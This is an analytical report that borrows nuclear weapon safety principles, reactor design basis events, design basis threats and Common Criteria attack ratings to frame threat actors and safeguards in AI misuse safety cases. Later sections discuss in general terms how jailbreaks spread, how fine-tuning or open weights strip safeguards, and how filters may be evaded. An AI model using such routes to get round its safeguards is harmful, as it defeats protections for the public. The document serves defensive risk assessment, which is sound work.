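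A longer list of accidents would not have helped much, because engineers couldn't predict what a circuit board would do in even one fire. Stevens therefore asked for an approach that did not depend on arguments about probability. He wanted his staff to put the safety parts on a table, state how each would behave in an accident, and invite sceptics to prove them wrong.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

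Sandia Laboratories' *Approaches for Achieving Nuclear Weapon Electrical System Safety in Abnormal Environments* (1972) is an early account of the result. It proposes making safety depend on a smaller portion of the weapon, which reduces the need to define abnormal environments precisely. The approach has three principles.

Isolation means keeping energy that could set off the weapon away from the parts that would respond to it. A strong barrier encloses the detonators and their firing circuits, forming what designers call an exclusion region. Intended signals enter through "strong links", rugged switches that stay open under stress. If a crash tears the cables outside the barrier, current can't get in, no matter which wires touch.

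A strong link is of little use if an accident can close it. Some older safety switches had a small motor that ran on 28 volts from the aircraft, which a loose wire could supply. Incompatibility means operating the switch with energy or information that an accident is very unlikely to reproduce. A modern strong link closes only after it receives a long, specific pattern called a unique signal. Weaver explains that the weapon doesn't store this pattern and that a wrong one locks the switch permanently. This also addresses the problem at Goldsboro, since a bomb that falls by accident may experience the acceleration of a real drop but will almost certainly not receive the pattern.

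No barrier survives every fire, so designers need inoperability. They build in a "weak link", a part the weapon needs to detonate, and make it from a material that fails at a known temperature, well below the point at which the barrier and strong links give way. The weapon therefore stops working before they fail. Wolfgang compares this to a race between an ice cream bar and a steel combination lock, in which the ice cream melts long before the lock softens.

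Wolfgang describes a transport accident in which a power line falls on a hypothetical weapon and its internal safety switch is lost. Two strong links remain, each with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, so if they fail independently, the chance of both failing is at most one in a million. If the vehicle's fuel then catches fire, the strong links may weaken and that calculation no longer holds, but by then the heat has destroyed the weak link. The designers don't need to know in advance what will burn, how long it will burn or whether the power line will fall first.

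Donnell's description of the aim as a design that is safe whether or not anyone accounted for the accident is a little too strong. The weak link has to get hot before the strong links fail, and a narrow jet of flame could conceivably heat them in the wrong order. Brewer more carefully describes using the *fewest* specific assumptions about the environment. He also acknowledges that engineers assert the numerical limits on the basis of physics, limited tests, quality control and expert judgement, and can't prove them by testing. The three principles replace a long list of accidents with a few physical assumptions that a sceptic can test, such as the order in which two materials fail.

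Multiplying the probabilities needs more care than the physics. Suppose one accident in 100,000 destroys both strong links at once, perhaps by crushing the part of the casing that holds them. The chance of losing both is then about eleven in a million, even though each link is as good as before. Brewer lists ways to make such joint failures less likely, including using different materials, locations and design teams for each link. Weaver warns that independence becomes harder to achieve as a design grows more complex.

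Some safety rules still use lists of accidents. For work on nuclear explosives, such as assembly and transport, the Department of Energy's order requires at least two independent measures to interrupt each credible scenario that leads to an unintended nuclear detonation or a violent reaction of the main explosive. If the second measure is missing, a senior official has to approve the work. Scenarios are more manageable here because the department controls the building, the tools and the procedure.

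The better designs were also slow to arrive. In his letter, Walske expected no increase in development time or cost, but Weaver reports that in 1990 only half the weapons in the stockpile had the new safety features. A weapon could remain in service for decades after engineers had identified its weaknesses.

### Reactors and the design basis

A reactor can't use quite the same approach, because its fuel keeps producing heat after the plant shuts down and must still be cooled. Regulators therefore choose the events that the cooling and its power supply must survive, called design basis events. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe them as justified worst cases that bound the space of possibilities, such as the largest credible tsunami or the biggest object that might hit the reactor building. More severe events are beyond the design basis.

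This method saves work when events can be ranked by severity. A wall that stops a ten-metre wave will also stop a five-metre wave, so one analysis covers every smaller tsunami. Engineers still need a separate worst case for each kind of event, and they need to account for two events happening at once.

The worst case has usually been based on past events. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Going Beyond the ‘Design-Basis Event’*, a commentary on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review after the Fukushima disaster, quotes the American rule. Under this rule, designers must consider the most severe natural events on record for the site and its region, and add a margin because the records are limited in accuracy, quantity and length. They must also combine the effects of natural events with those of normal operation and accidents.

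The margin matters because a plant may well face an event larger than any on record. If the years are alike and independent, the chance that the next *m* years bring an event larger than any in the previous *n* years is *m*/(*n* + *m*). For a plant that runs for 40 years and relies on a 100-year record, that chance is 29%. A 400-year record reduces it to about 9%, which is still high for a nuclear plant. The formula does not estimate how much larger the new event will be.

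In the 1960s, the designers of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan planned for a tsunami of about 3.1 metres, based on the one that crossed the Pacific after an earthquake in Chile in 1960. By 2002 the plant's operator, TEPCO, had raised the figure to 5.7 metres. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 reached about 14 to 15 metres and flooded the site, where the main buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. The water disabled most of the emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

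The American task force concluded that the designers had chosen the tsunami too optimistically and had not fully considered the historical record. The danger could also be foreseen without a local precedent. In 2008 TEPCO made a trial calculation that assumed a large earthquake off the Fukushima coast, where none of that kind was on record, and got a wave of up to 15.7 metres. The company did not raise its defences in response. The larger wave was foreseeable in the sense that someone had calculated it, but the design basis did not include it.

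The task force also criticised the method for giving plants little reason to prepare for anything worse than the chosen event. It recommended more probabilistic analysis and a further layer of defence to limit the damage when an event exceeds the design basis. In March 2012 the commission ordered US plants to prepare ways of keeping the fuel cool after losing all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water, and in 2019 it made such preparations a permanent requirement. Japan created a new regulator, whose July 2013 standards made previously voluntary measures against severe accidents compulsory.

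The American order starts from the loss of power and cooling, whatever caused it. A plant that can cope with that loss is better prepared for a tsunami, an ice storm or an event nobody has thought of. The regulators' idea was much like the one developed at Sandia forty years earlier, but they kept the design basis and added the new requirement to it.

### What an AI safety case can borrow

The most useful habit is to estimate separately how likely a model is to give serious help with a harm when a given safeguard is not working, and how often that safeguard is not working. A single combined figure could look low for a very dangerous model if its filter seldom fails, just as a bomb that did badly in crashes could meet the old weapon requirement. The developer also has to say whether "one in a million" means per request, per attacker or per year of service, because these are very different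 risks for a popular model.

AI developers may also be able to design for conditions that nobody listed. A hosted service could withhold every answer that a separate check has not approved. If the check stopped working, users would get no answer, whether it had crashed, run out of memory or lost its network connection. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly recommend a simple, well-understood "guard" to monitor a component that engineers don't understand well enough to trust.

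The best argument for the comparison is that the weapons engineers of 1968 faced much the same problems as AI developers. They had few accidents to learn from, too many failure paths to analyse, and circuits that behaved in surprising ways under stress. They made progress without solving any of these problems, by designing the weapons so that safety depended on a few simple parts. Aviation offers some support for putting the effort into specifying the range of conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute modern aircraft accidents involving critical systems to safety requirements that missed or misjudged a hazard. They know of none caused by a failure to implement the requirements.

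However, those few simple parts were predictable because of physics. A metal melts at a known temperature in any fire, but developers have no comparable law for predicting what a trained network will do with an unfamiliar request. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that developers have to test the network from the outside, for example by red teaming, which gives very low confidence by the standards of critical systems. If the guard is itself a trained classifier, as filters for harmful requests often are, it has the same weakness. The simple guard works much better for questions with simple answers, such as whether a check has run, than for deciding whether a chemistry question is dangerous.

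Inoperability is also hard to reproduce in an AI model. A developer might remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model lacks something an attacker needs. But unlike the melting of a weak link, this removal may be reversible. An attacker may be able to supply the missing material in a request or, if the model is openly released, train it back in.

Weapons designs are also stable. A weapon may remain in service for thirty years with strict controls on design changes, so evidence about its parts stays relevant. AI developers often replace or retrain their models within months. They also can't use accident frequencies to estimate misuse, because the number of attempts depends on what people want, what they have heard and whether earlier attempts worked.

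Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can list an adequate set of design basis events for AI, since the possible events vary in so many ways. Attacks on a model can't be ranked by severity as waves can, and a safeguard that stops an expert's elaborate attack may still miss a crude trick that the expert never tried. A developer therefore can't test only the worst attack and assume its safeguards will stop the rest.

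The strongest objection is that attackers look for weaknesses, while accidents happen by chance. Loose wires are very unlikely to produce a unique signal, but a person who has learned the pattern could send it. The weapons programme has never relied on its accident criteria to deal with such people. Around 1969 Stevens set up a task group on acceptable risk, partly to consider a device that would destroy a weapon to prevent its misuse. The group found deliberate acts especially troublesome, and the work stopped.

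This objection seems decisive against borrowing the numbers. A developer that claims a one-in-a-million failure rate because its two filters each miss one attack in a thousand assumes that attackers won't look for an input that gets past both. The objection is much weaker against borrowing the methods for crashes, outages and mistakes, where nobody is searching for a gap. For deliberate attacks, the nuclear industry uses a separate description of the adversary, the design basis threat, which specifies the attackers a site's guards and barriers must be able to defeat.

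## Limits for attackers: design basis threats and attack ratings

Engineers have two established ways to limit how capable an attacker a defence must withstand. The nuclear industry uses a design basis threat, which describes the adversary. Laboratories that certify computer products under the Common Criteria, an international standard, instead score the effort an attack would take. A product passes if the laboratory finds no attack within the effort its certificate covers.

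### Five steps to a design basis threat

The usual reference for the nuclear method is *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published for governments in 2021. It divides the method into five steps.

The government begins by assigning roles. A nuclear regulator usually has no intelligence service, so it needs help from the security agencies, the police, the armed forces and computer security centres. Nuclear site operators also contribute because they know about local threats and can estimate the cost of security measures.

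These bodies then carry out a threat assessment. They collect information on possible attackers from several sources, discard what isn't credible and record the rest. In the third step, the responsible authority turns the assessment into a threat statement. For a site where an attack could have severe consequences, the statement should normally be a design basis threat. For less dangerous material, the government may prefer a "representative threat statement", which is less detailed and not tailored to a particular site.

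The fourth step is to use the statement in regulation. A regulator can give the design basis threat to the operator, who works out how such an adversary might attack the site and designs security to stop it. Alternatively, the regulator can work out the attacks itself and issue a list of required measures without sharing the threat information. Governments may also combine the two approaches.

The last step is to keep the statement up to date. The IAEA suggests reviewing it every 12 to 18 months, and also after events such as an attack elsewhere or a change in what a site stores. If attackers suddenly acquire a dangerous new capability, the authorities and operators should respond at once and revise the statement later. They can agree in advance which measures to add at each level of alert.

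### Describing the adversary

The IAEA lists twenty attributes to consider for each threat, but accepts that information on some may be missing. The main attributes fall into eight groups.

| Attribute | What the assessors try to establish |
|---|---|
| Motive and intention | Whether the reasons are political, financial, ideological or personal, and whether the aim is theft, sabotage or information |
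| Persistence and dedication | How long the attackers would keep trying and whether they would risk their lives |
| Number | How many people would attack, coordinate and give support |
| Tools | Weapons, explosives, equipment, communications and vehicles |
| Skills | Planning, engineering, military experience and computer skills |
| Knowledge of the target | Layout, procedures, security plans and suppliers |
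| Money | How much the attackers have, where it comes from and how they get access to it |
| Insiders | How many staff might help, whether they would use violence, and whether others could coerce or deceive them |

The assessment describes adversaries and leaves specific attack scenarios for later. If it describes six trained people with explosives and a helper on the staff, the operator has to consider every route those people could take into the plant. Had the assessment described a raid on the main gate, the operator might have strengthened the gate and overlooked a weak fence behind the turbine hall.

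Assessors should also consider credible capabilities that no attacker has yet demonstrated. The IAEA warns that security designed only for currently known threats might not work against future ones. It is hard to decide which capabilities are credible when there is no past attack to point to. The agency advises assessors to weigh the trustworthiness and technical expertise of each source, and to look at threats to other critical infrastructure for comparison.

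The authority then screens the list. It can drop an adversary who couldn't cause unacceptable harm, but it shouldn't drop one just because the site's present security would stop them. The IAEA explains in a footnote that if the statement omits that adversary, an operator may later remove the measures that kept the adversary out. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it excluded novices from its covered range because its filters already block them.

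Authorities should be similarly cautious about excluding a highly capable group for lack of motive, since motives are harder to observe than equipment. They should record the reason for every exclusion and reconsider the exclusion when new information arrives.

When the authority combines the remaining adversaries into types, each type should have traits that could realistically occur together. An adversary with a government's engineers, a fanatic's willingness to die and a criminal gang's contacts inside the plant may not match any real one. Planning for that adversary would be safe but expensive, and an operator could fairly object that the threat was unrealistic.

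### Policy adjustments and the limit of the operator's duty

The authority then adjusts the threat assessment for policy to produce the design basis threat. It may assume stronger attackers than the evidence supports, to allow for poor intelligence or for threats that grow during a plant's life. It may also consider public confidence and the concerns of neighbouring countries. The IAEA expects these factors to raise the assumed capabilities, while a cost-benefit analysis may lower them.

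The state also has to decide how capable an attacker a private operator can be expected to handle. Attackers below that threshold go into the design basis threat. The state has the main responsibility for protecting against stronger attackers and responding to them, although the operator may still have to help or limit the damage. The state should have a contingency plan for these attackers, coordinated with the operator's plan.

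Someone therefore remains responsible for attackers beyond the design basis threat. This is easy to overlook when applying the method to AI. A developer may have good reasons to exclude a foreign intelligence service from its safety case, but unless a government has agreed to deal with that service, the public bears the risk. The safety case should identify who, if anyone, has accepted responsibility for the attackers it excludes.

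### What American plants must withstand

US federal rules have included design basis threats since 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors. *Purpose and scope*, section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, is the current rule and contains one threat for sabotage that would release radiation and another for the theft of material usable in nuclear weapons.

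The sabotage threat is a force of well-trained people, "willing to kill or be killed", who know which equipment to attack. They may attack in one group or several, using force, stealth or deception. They have automatic weapons with silencers, explosives, incapacitating agents, and vehicles for land and water. Someone inside the plant may give them information, disable alarms or join in the violence. The rule separately lists an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and water, and a cyber attack.

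The public rule does not state the number of attackers or the size of the bombs. The NRC gives plant operators a more detailed version but keeps it confidential because it could help someone plan an attack. Outsiders can therefore see what kind of adversary the plants prepare for, but they can't judge whether the assumed force is large enough.

A plant must stop this force from destroying or disabling vital equipment, but it does not have to defeat the attackers. If they damage an office and escape, the defence has still succeeded. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that a duty to "defeat" attackers might require offensive tactics that the law forbids private guards to use.

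Since 1967 the rules have also excused operators from defending against an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. The Congressional Research Service (2008) traces this exemption to fears that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. When the NRC revised the design basis threat in 2003, it didn't use the exemption to excuse plants from defending against al Qaeda. But it argued that a private security force cannot reasonably be expected to stop every threat, and gave air attacks as an example.

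The version that the NRC adopted in *Design Basis Threat* (2007) covers attacks by land, water and the internet but not by air, as World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* notes. Operators have no duty to prevent an air attack, which is mainly the federal government's responsibility, but they have to prepare for the consequences. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014), a 2009 rule requires them to have procedures for specific aircraft threats.

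### Mock attacks

The NRC has tested plants with mock attacks, called force-on-force inspections, since 1991. In the version GAO observed, a professional team tried to reach a "target set", the minimum equipment it would have to disable to cause a release of radiation. The team could use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. An inspection usually consisted of three exercises over three days.

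Stopping this team doesn't show how a plant would fare against a slightly larger force. The NRC had recently approved tougher exercises, but only for plants that clearly succeeded in the first two and volunteered. GAO also saw a lapse in secrecy that may have let one plant's guards learn of the planned attack. If they did, their performance would be weak evidence of how they would handle a real one.

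Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the commissioners voted in April 2026 to phase out NRC-led force-on-force exercises by 2028. Operators will then run the exercises while the NRC observes. The NRC will still choose the target and, according to NRC (2026), keep the authority to review and approve the scenarios. It will also stop labelling the outcomes "effective" or "ineffective".

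Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that operators know their plants best and can make the exercises more realistic. He also argued that the labels made people focus on winning instead of learning. Both points are reasonable. But operators have an interest in the exercises going well, and it is harder to tell whether a plant met the standard without a stated outcome.

In June 2026, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed further changes. These would remove the minimum of ten armed responders at each reactor site, let operators rely partly or, with the commission's approval, entirely on the police or other outside forces, and halve tactical drills to two a year. Operators would still have to protect against the threat in section 73.1, so a reader who checked only the description of the adversary would miss these changes. The protection a design basis threat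 gives depends heavily on how often and how independently somebody tests the defences against it.

The proposal also includes an idea similar to the one behind the weapons designs that Sandia developed after 1968. If an operator could show, without counting on guards, alarms or action by staff, that nothing within the adversary's capabilities would cause a release above the dose limits, the plant would be exempt from the rest of the main physical security rule for reactors. It would still have to meet some other requirements, such as those on cybersecurity and staff access.

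### The 2006 criticism

GAO examined how the NRC had revised its design basis threat in April 2003, after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It found the process generally logical and well defined. Trained staff had screened intelligence reports and asked, for example, which groups had used a weapon, how often, and whether in a stable country or a war zone. They set the number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells.

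The staff sent a draft to the nuclear industry and other interested parties in January 2003. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb. It argued that such large bombs were improbable, that the authorities would probably detect one, and that some sites didn't have enough land to place barriers far enough away. The staff reduced the bomb to the size the institute proposed.

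The staff also dropped several weapons that the institute had objected to. The institute objected partly because of cost, estimating that defending against one of the proposed weapons would initially cost $1 million to $7 million per site.

The commissioners then removed two more weapons. The staff had reported that one had been found in US weapons caches, and that the other was readily available and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The document summarising the commissioners' changes contained no reason for removing them. GAO accepted that the commissioners could consider what was reasonable for a private force, but criticised them for having no explicit criteria for judging this.

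NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not from the industry's objections. They had analysed the threat and consulted the industry at the same time to finish sooner. They also said that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion, and that the commissioners had already explained their votes in the voting record.

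The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed with the formal recommendations, but it changed its procedure. GAO later reported that the threat analysts would give senior managers an initial assessment of a proposed revision before collecting comments on it. A different branch would make the first evaluation of the comments.

The auditors wrote that the process created the appearance that the industry had weakened the threat, but they did not prove that it had. The institute's arguments about the bomb show why the question is hard to settle. They combined evidence about attackers (the rarity of large bombs) with a fact about the defender (a shortage of land). The same staff weighed both and produced a single figure, so nobody could tell how much each had contributed.

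A comparison with the Department of Energy gives the criticism some support. The department used similar intelligence for comparable facilities, but its design basis threat included several weapons that the NRC's did not. The NRC's staff had considered some of these weapons and removed them during drafting. The two agencies may have read the evidence differently, but the NRC could have defended its position more easily if it had recorded its estimate of the threat before asking what plants could afford.

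The staff recommended against including infiltration by air because attackers had rarely used it against fixed sites. Before excluding it under the later IAEA guidance, they would also have to consider whether a group could credibly use the method for the first time.

### Attack potential in product certification

The Common Criteria cover products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Evaluators work from a companion manual, the Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation. Under its 2022 edition, they score an attack on five factors and add the scores to get the attack potential, a measure of the effort needed to find and carry out the attack.

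| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day 0, one week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
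| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A proficient attacker knows how products of this type usually handle security, while an expert understands the underlying methods. "Multiple experts" means separate steps of the attack need experts from different fields. Restricted knowledge is information the maker shares with partners under a confidentiality agreement, and only a few individuals hold critical knowledge. The window of opportunity reflects how long the attacker needs access to the product, or how many samples the attack uses. Standard equipment is readily available, and bespoke equipment may have to be specially made.

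Evaluators add the points and look up the total.

| Total | Attack potential required | Strongest attacker the product resists |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None that the scale rates |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High |

The level of attacker that the product must resist is set before testing begins. If evaluators find a vulnerability that an attacker at that level could exploit in the product's intended setting, the product fails unless its maker fixes the problem. A vulnerability that takes more effort to exploit is called "residual", and the product can pass with it. The result therefore depends on the easiest successful attack.

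Suppose a laboratory tests a file server and finds that an outsider could read other people's files. Finding the flaw and preparing the attack take three weeks (4 points) and a proficient attacker (3). The attacker needs a confidential design document that the maker shares with partners (3) and a few hours of access to the victim's server (1). An ordinary laptop is enough (0). The total is 11, so the attack requires Enhanced-Basic potential. The server could still be certified as resistant to Basic attackers, but not to stronger ones.

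A layman could also reach 11 points by learning one critical secret (11) and using it within a day, with unlimited access and standard equipment. The two attacks get the same rating but call for different precautions. Better code might stop the first, while preventing the second depends on a few employees keeping a secret. Anyone who uses the scale should therefore report the five scores along with the total.

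The score also combines the work of finding an attack with the work of carrying it out. This can be misleading when attackers share their methods, because an attack that took one person three weeks may take the next an afternoon. Guidance for smart cards therefore scores the two stages separately. The same distinction matters for a universal jailbreak, which thousands of people may copy after one skilled person discovers it.

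### Fixing the attacker or fixing the effort

A design basis threat, used in nuclear security, specifies an adversary, and the operator has to show that its defences would hold against that adversary. A Common Criteria level specifies how much effort a product must resist, whoever the attacker is. Both consider the attacker's skills, tools and knowledge of the target, but a design basis threat also covers motive, number of attackers, money and insiders. Under the Common Criteria, motive can influence which level of resistance a product needs, but it does not count towards an attack's rating.

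This makes a rating easier to compare and publish. A buyer can use it to choose between two firewalls without knowing who might attack them, whereas the important details of a design basis threat are specific to a country or site and usually secret. But anyone calculating risk also needs to know how many people can make the required effort and whether any of them want to, and a rating includes neither.

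Clymer and colleagues' example safety case draws on both methods by specifying a type of attacker, the novice, and a minimum length of attempt. Fuller profiles of the actors would add attributes missing from its short definition, such as access to insiders.

### When attack tools become cheaper

Both methods depend on what attackers can do at a particular time. If tools improve quickly, a design basis threat may describe the right attackers but list outdated equipment. A small group may acquire a capability that the authority had assumed only governments could have. The mock attackers, limited to the tools on the old list, would then keep losing to a defence that the real group could overcome.

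Suppose the cost of a certain attack halves every six months. The IAEA suggests routine reviews at least every 18 months, by which time the attack would cost an eighth as much. Many more groups might then afford it, including some that the authority had screened out as incapable. The division of responsibility would also work less well, since a state that had prepared for a few powerful enemies might find that many amateurs had crossed the threshold.

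Revising the design basis threat more often would help, but physical defences take time to change. After the 2003 revision, the NRC's commissioners expected a period of "regulatory stability" so that plants could adjust. A software developer can usually change its safeguards faster than a plant can, so it has less reason to wait for a scheduled review.

A rating becomes outdated in a different way, when new tools make an attack easier. Suppose someone releases a free program that automates most of the attack on the file server. A layman can now do in two days what took a proficient attacker three weeks. The points for time fall from 4 to 1 and those for expertise from 3 to 0, which reduces the total from 11 to 5. Although the server is unchanged, it no longer resists even a Basic attacker.

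The certificate might still be valid, since certificates under the EU's scheme based on the Common Criteria can normally last up to five years. If the cost of an attack halved every six months over that time, it would fall to about a thousandth of the original. The scale's definitions allow for some of this change, since specialised equipment counts as standard once anyone can easily get it. But the score changes only if an evaluator recalculates it.

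Recalculating the score of a known attack is fairly quick, and a drop to a lower band is a clear warning. Recalculation is much less useful for attacks that nobody has found, which cheaper tools may also uncover. For those, the developer needs testers to search again with the latest tools, and a new estimate of who else can now get those tools.

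## Listing the actors, routes and resources for an AI system

An AI developer usually has to write its own description of the adversary, whereas a nuclear operator gets one from the government and a firewall maker can pick a resistance level from a published scale. The UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards include this description in the first of five steps, where the developer states what its safeguards must achieve. The developer then describes the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

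For the first step, the institute suggests turning rules for users into requirements on the safeguards. For example, a usage policy that forbids malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model. This makes the developer responsible for the result, but "users" still covers everyone from a teenager to an intelligence service. The institute therefore recommends also naming the threat actors and any assumptions.

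A developer can fill in those two items in seven steps. These steps produce a list of combinations of harm, actor and access route, and a record of what the developer left out.

### Step 1: State the harm and its threshold

The writer starts with the harm, the unit that measures it, and the level that would be unacceptable. Clymer and colleagues leave the unit open but suggest expected deaths or financial damage per year. The figure should cover only the harm the model adds. The NIST draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2025) takes the same approach and compares the model with the tools attackers already have.

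Safety researchers disagree about whether the threshold should be a number. Clymer and colleagues convert the verbal risk levels in a company's policy into numbers, because their argument ends in a calculation. Goemans and colleagues prefer to claim in words that there is "no unacceptable cyber risk". They think nobody can yet evaluate numerical thresholds for frontier AI reliably, and that tying test scores to such a threshold would suggest more rigour than exists.

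They are probably right about the rigour, but without a number the writer can't tell whether the attackers left out of the range matter when added together. A writer who distrusts any single figure can give a high and a low one and see whether the range of misuse changes.

Goemans and colleagues point out that a full safety case must show that risks which are acceptable individually are also acceptable in total. This requires adding up the thresholds. If a developer allows ten expected deaths a year from each of five kinds of harm, it allows fifty a year in total.

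### Step 2: Break the harm into pathways

The model may help with only some of the tasks in a harm pathway. The U.S. AI Safety Institute observes that serious harm often also requires physical infrastructure, a means of distribution or difficult practical work. The writer should therefore list the tasks in order and mark the ones where the model could help. The unmarked tasks matter too, because controls on physical materials may do more to prevent the harm than any filter on the model.

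A few broad pathways are quicker to test than many narrow ones, but they are less precise because they group together people who need quite different help. A reasonable rule is to split a pathway whenever the actors, or the help they want, differ. The U.S. institute gives the example of a model that finds software vulnerabilities automatically. A criminal organisation and a nation state might use it in different ways, so each needs its own pathway.

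The writer must also claim that the list is complete enough. The U.S. institute recommends using real data, case studies, expert opinion and evidence from similar models already in use to look for gaps. MIRI (2024), a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, responded to an earlier draft of the guidance. It was not confident that developers could carry out the recommendations effectively, given how poorly people understood AI systems and threat modelling.

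It is hardest to be confident that the list of pathways is complete, since no test of the model will reveal a pathway that nobody thought of. As a partial check, two groups of experts can draw up lists separately. If one group finds 20 pathways, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists, they have found 23 between them. The method biologists use to estimate animal populations from repeated captures gives a total of 20 × 15 / 12 = 25, so about two are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because experts with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

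### Step 3: Describe each actor

An actor profile needs at least six entries: skill, money, time, group size, access, and knowledge of the safeguards. This list shortens the one the IAEA uses to describe nuclear threats. "Access" means any access beyond what an ordinary customer gets, such as through a job at the developer.

The list should have two entries for skill, one for knowing how to carry out the harm and one for knowing how to get past an AI system's safeguards, because a person may have one without the other.

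Clymer and colleagues' example safety case defines a "novice" as someone with little or no experience and less than $30,000 whose attempt lasts more than two weeks. This definition is a good starting point because a developer can recruit and pay a red team to match it. It is less clear which borderline cases it covers.

A novice with $20,000 who pays an expert $8,000 for help still fits the definition, so whether the safety case covers the purchase depends on what the money bought. The example case covers the purchase of a jailbreak well, because its red team may use any resource that novices could, including cash, crowd-work platforms and black markets. The developer also buys jailbreaks itself when their price falls below what a novice might pay.

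If the money bought expertise in the harmful field, the definition is less clear. It doesn't specify whether experts should allow for hired help when they estimate how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of time, and the case relies on those estimates. The simplest fix is to treat any skill the actor could afford to hire as the actor's own.

The definition of a novice also covers some very able people, such as a professional security tester who has $10,000 and knows nothing about the harmful field. Clymer and colleagues require red-team members to be more competent *on average* than individual novices, and they hire contractors for their skill at evading safeguards. But an average is the wrong measure if methods spread, because one gifted novice who publishes a jailbreak raises the ability of all the others. The profile should therefore describe the evasion skill of the most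 skilled novice.

The definition of a novice is limited to an individual, or "lone wolf", so it excludes groups that pool their resources. Four friends with $10,000 each are all novices on their own, but together they have $40,000 and four times the working hours. The writer could allow groups up to a certain size, or set limits for each attempt, such as $30,000 and ten person-weeks in total. Limits per attempt are easier to test because the developer can give the red team exactly that budget. The profile should still include group size, since four people can open four accounts and pass four identity checks.

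A less obvious flaw in the two-week minimum is that a more helpful model could reduce the number of attempts counted. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice can't succeed in less than two weeks. But if an attempt takes 20 weeks without AI and the model makes the work ten times faster, the novice finishes in exactly two weeks and the attempt no longer counts. To avoid this, the writer should set the minimum well below the shortest time in which success seems possible with the safeguards off.

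Everyone who might plausibly attempt the harm should fit either an actor profile or a recorded exclusion. For example, a person with $200,000 and no experience has too much money to be a novice and too little skill to fit most descriptions of a professional, so a list with only those two profiles could miss them.

### A scale for stronger actors

For actors more capable than a novice, a developer can borrow a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. RAND introduced five "operational capacity" levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) for actors who might steal a model. Each level describes the resources for a single operation.

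| Level | People and skill | Time | Budget | Existing resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has less of this but has access to sensitive resources |
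| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state support, such as legal cover |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 2024 definitions of the levels and extends their use to the theft of the techniques and know-how behind a model. It lists 44 methods of attack, six of them new. Its experts judged several feasible even for OC1, such as using exposed passwords or badly configured systems, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that only large organisations can steal from it.

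Know-how is also easier to take than a large file of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Details of how a filter works can presumably leak the same way, so a profile that assumes outsiders don't know the safeguards needs good evidence for that assumption.

The scale needs some adjustment for misuse because it measures skill in information security, which may have little to do with skill in the harmful field. Clymer and colleagues' novice, for example, can have three times the budget of an OC2 actor but none of the expertise, so it fits no level. The writer still has to state the actor's skill in the harmful field separately.

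RAND grouped criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment. A misuse range should list them separately, since an employee may be able to get past the safeguards without attacking them.

RAND's estimates of what each level can do apply to a single operation, but the most capable countries can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If 100 operations each had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 87%. The budgets can also mislead, because a state that already has the tools pays only to use them again. An attack that would cost a newcomer far more than OC4's $10 million budget may therefore be possible at OC4.

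### Step 4: State the access route

Whether an actor is dangerous can depend on the route they use to reach the model. On a public interface, such as a chat website, people use the model with all its safeguards in place. A developer interface lets customers send requests automatically from their own programs and build the model into other products, where some of the website's safeguards may be missing.

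Fine-tuning lets customers train a model further on their own examples, which may weaken its training to refuse harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists a new fine-tuning interface among the developments that can affect a model's capabilities. A developer that opens such an interface therefore adds a route to the model and may also change the model that people reach through it.

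A developer may give vetted customers access to capabilities it withholds from the public. Clymer and colleagues give the example of university virologists. The range of misuse then has to include an impostor who passes the checks, a thief who takes over a real customer's account, and a real customer who decides to do harm. With open weights, anyone can run a copy of the model without the developer's filters, identity checks or account bans.

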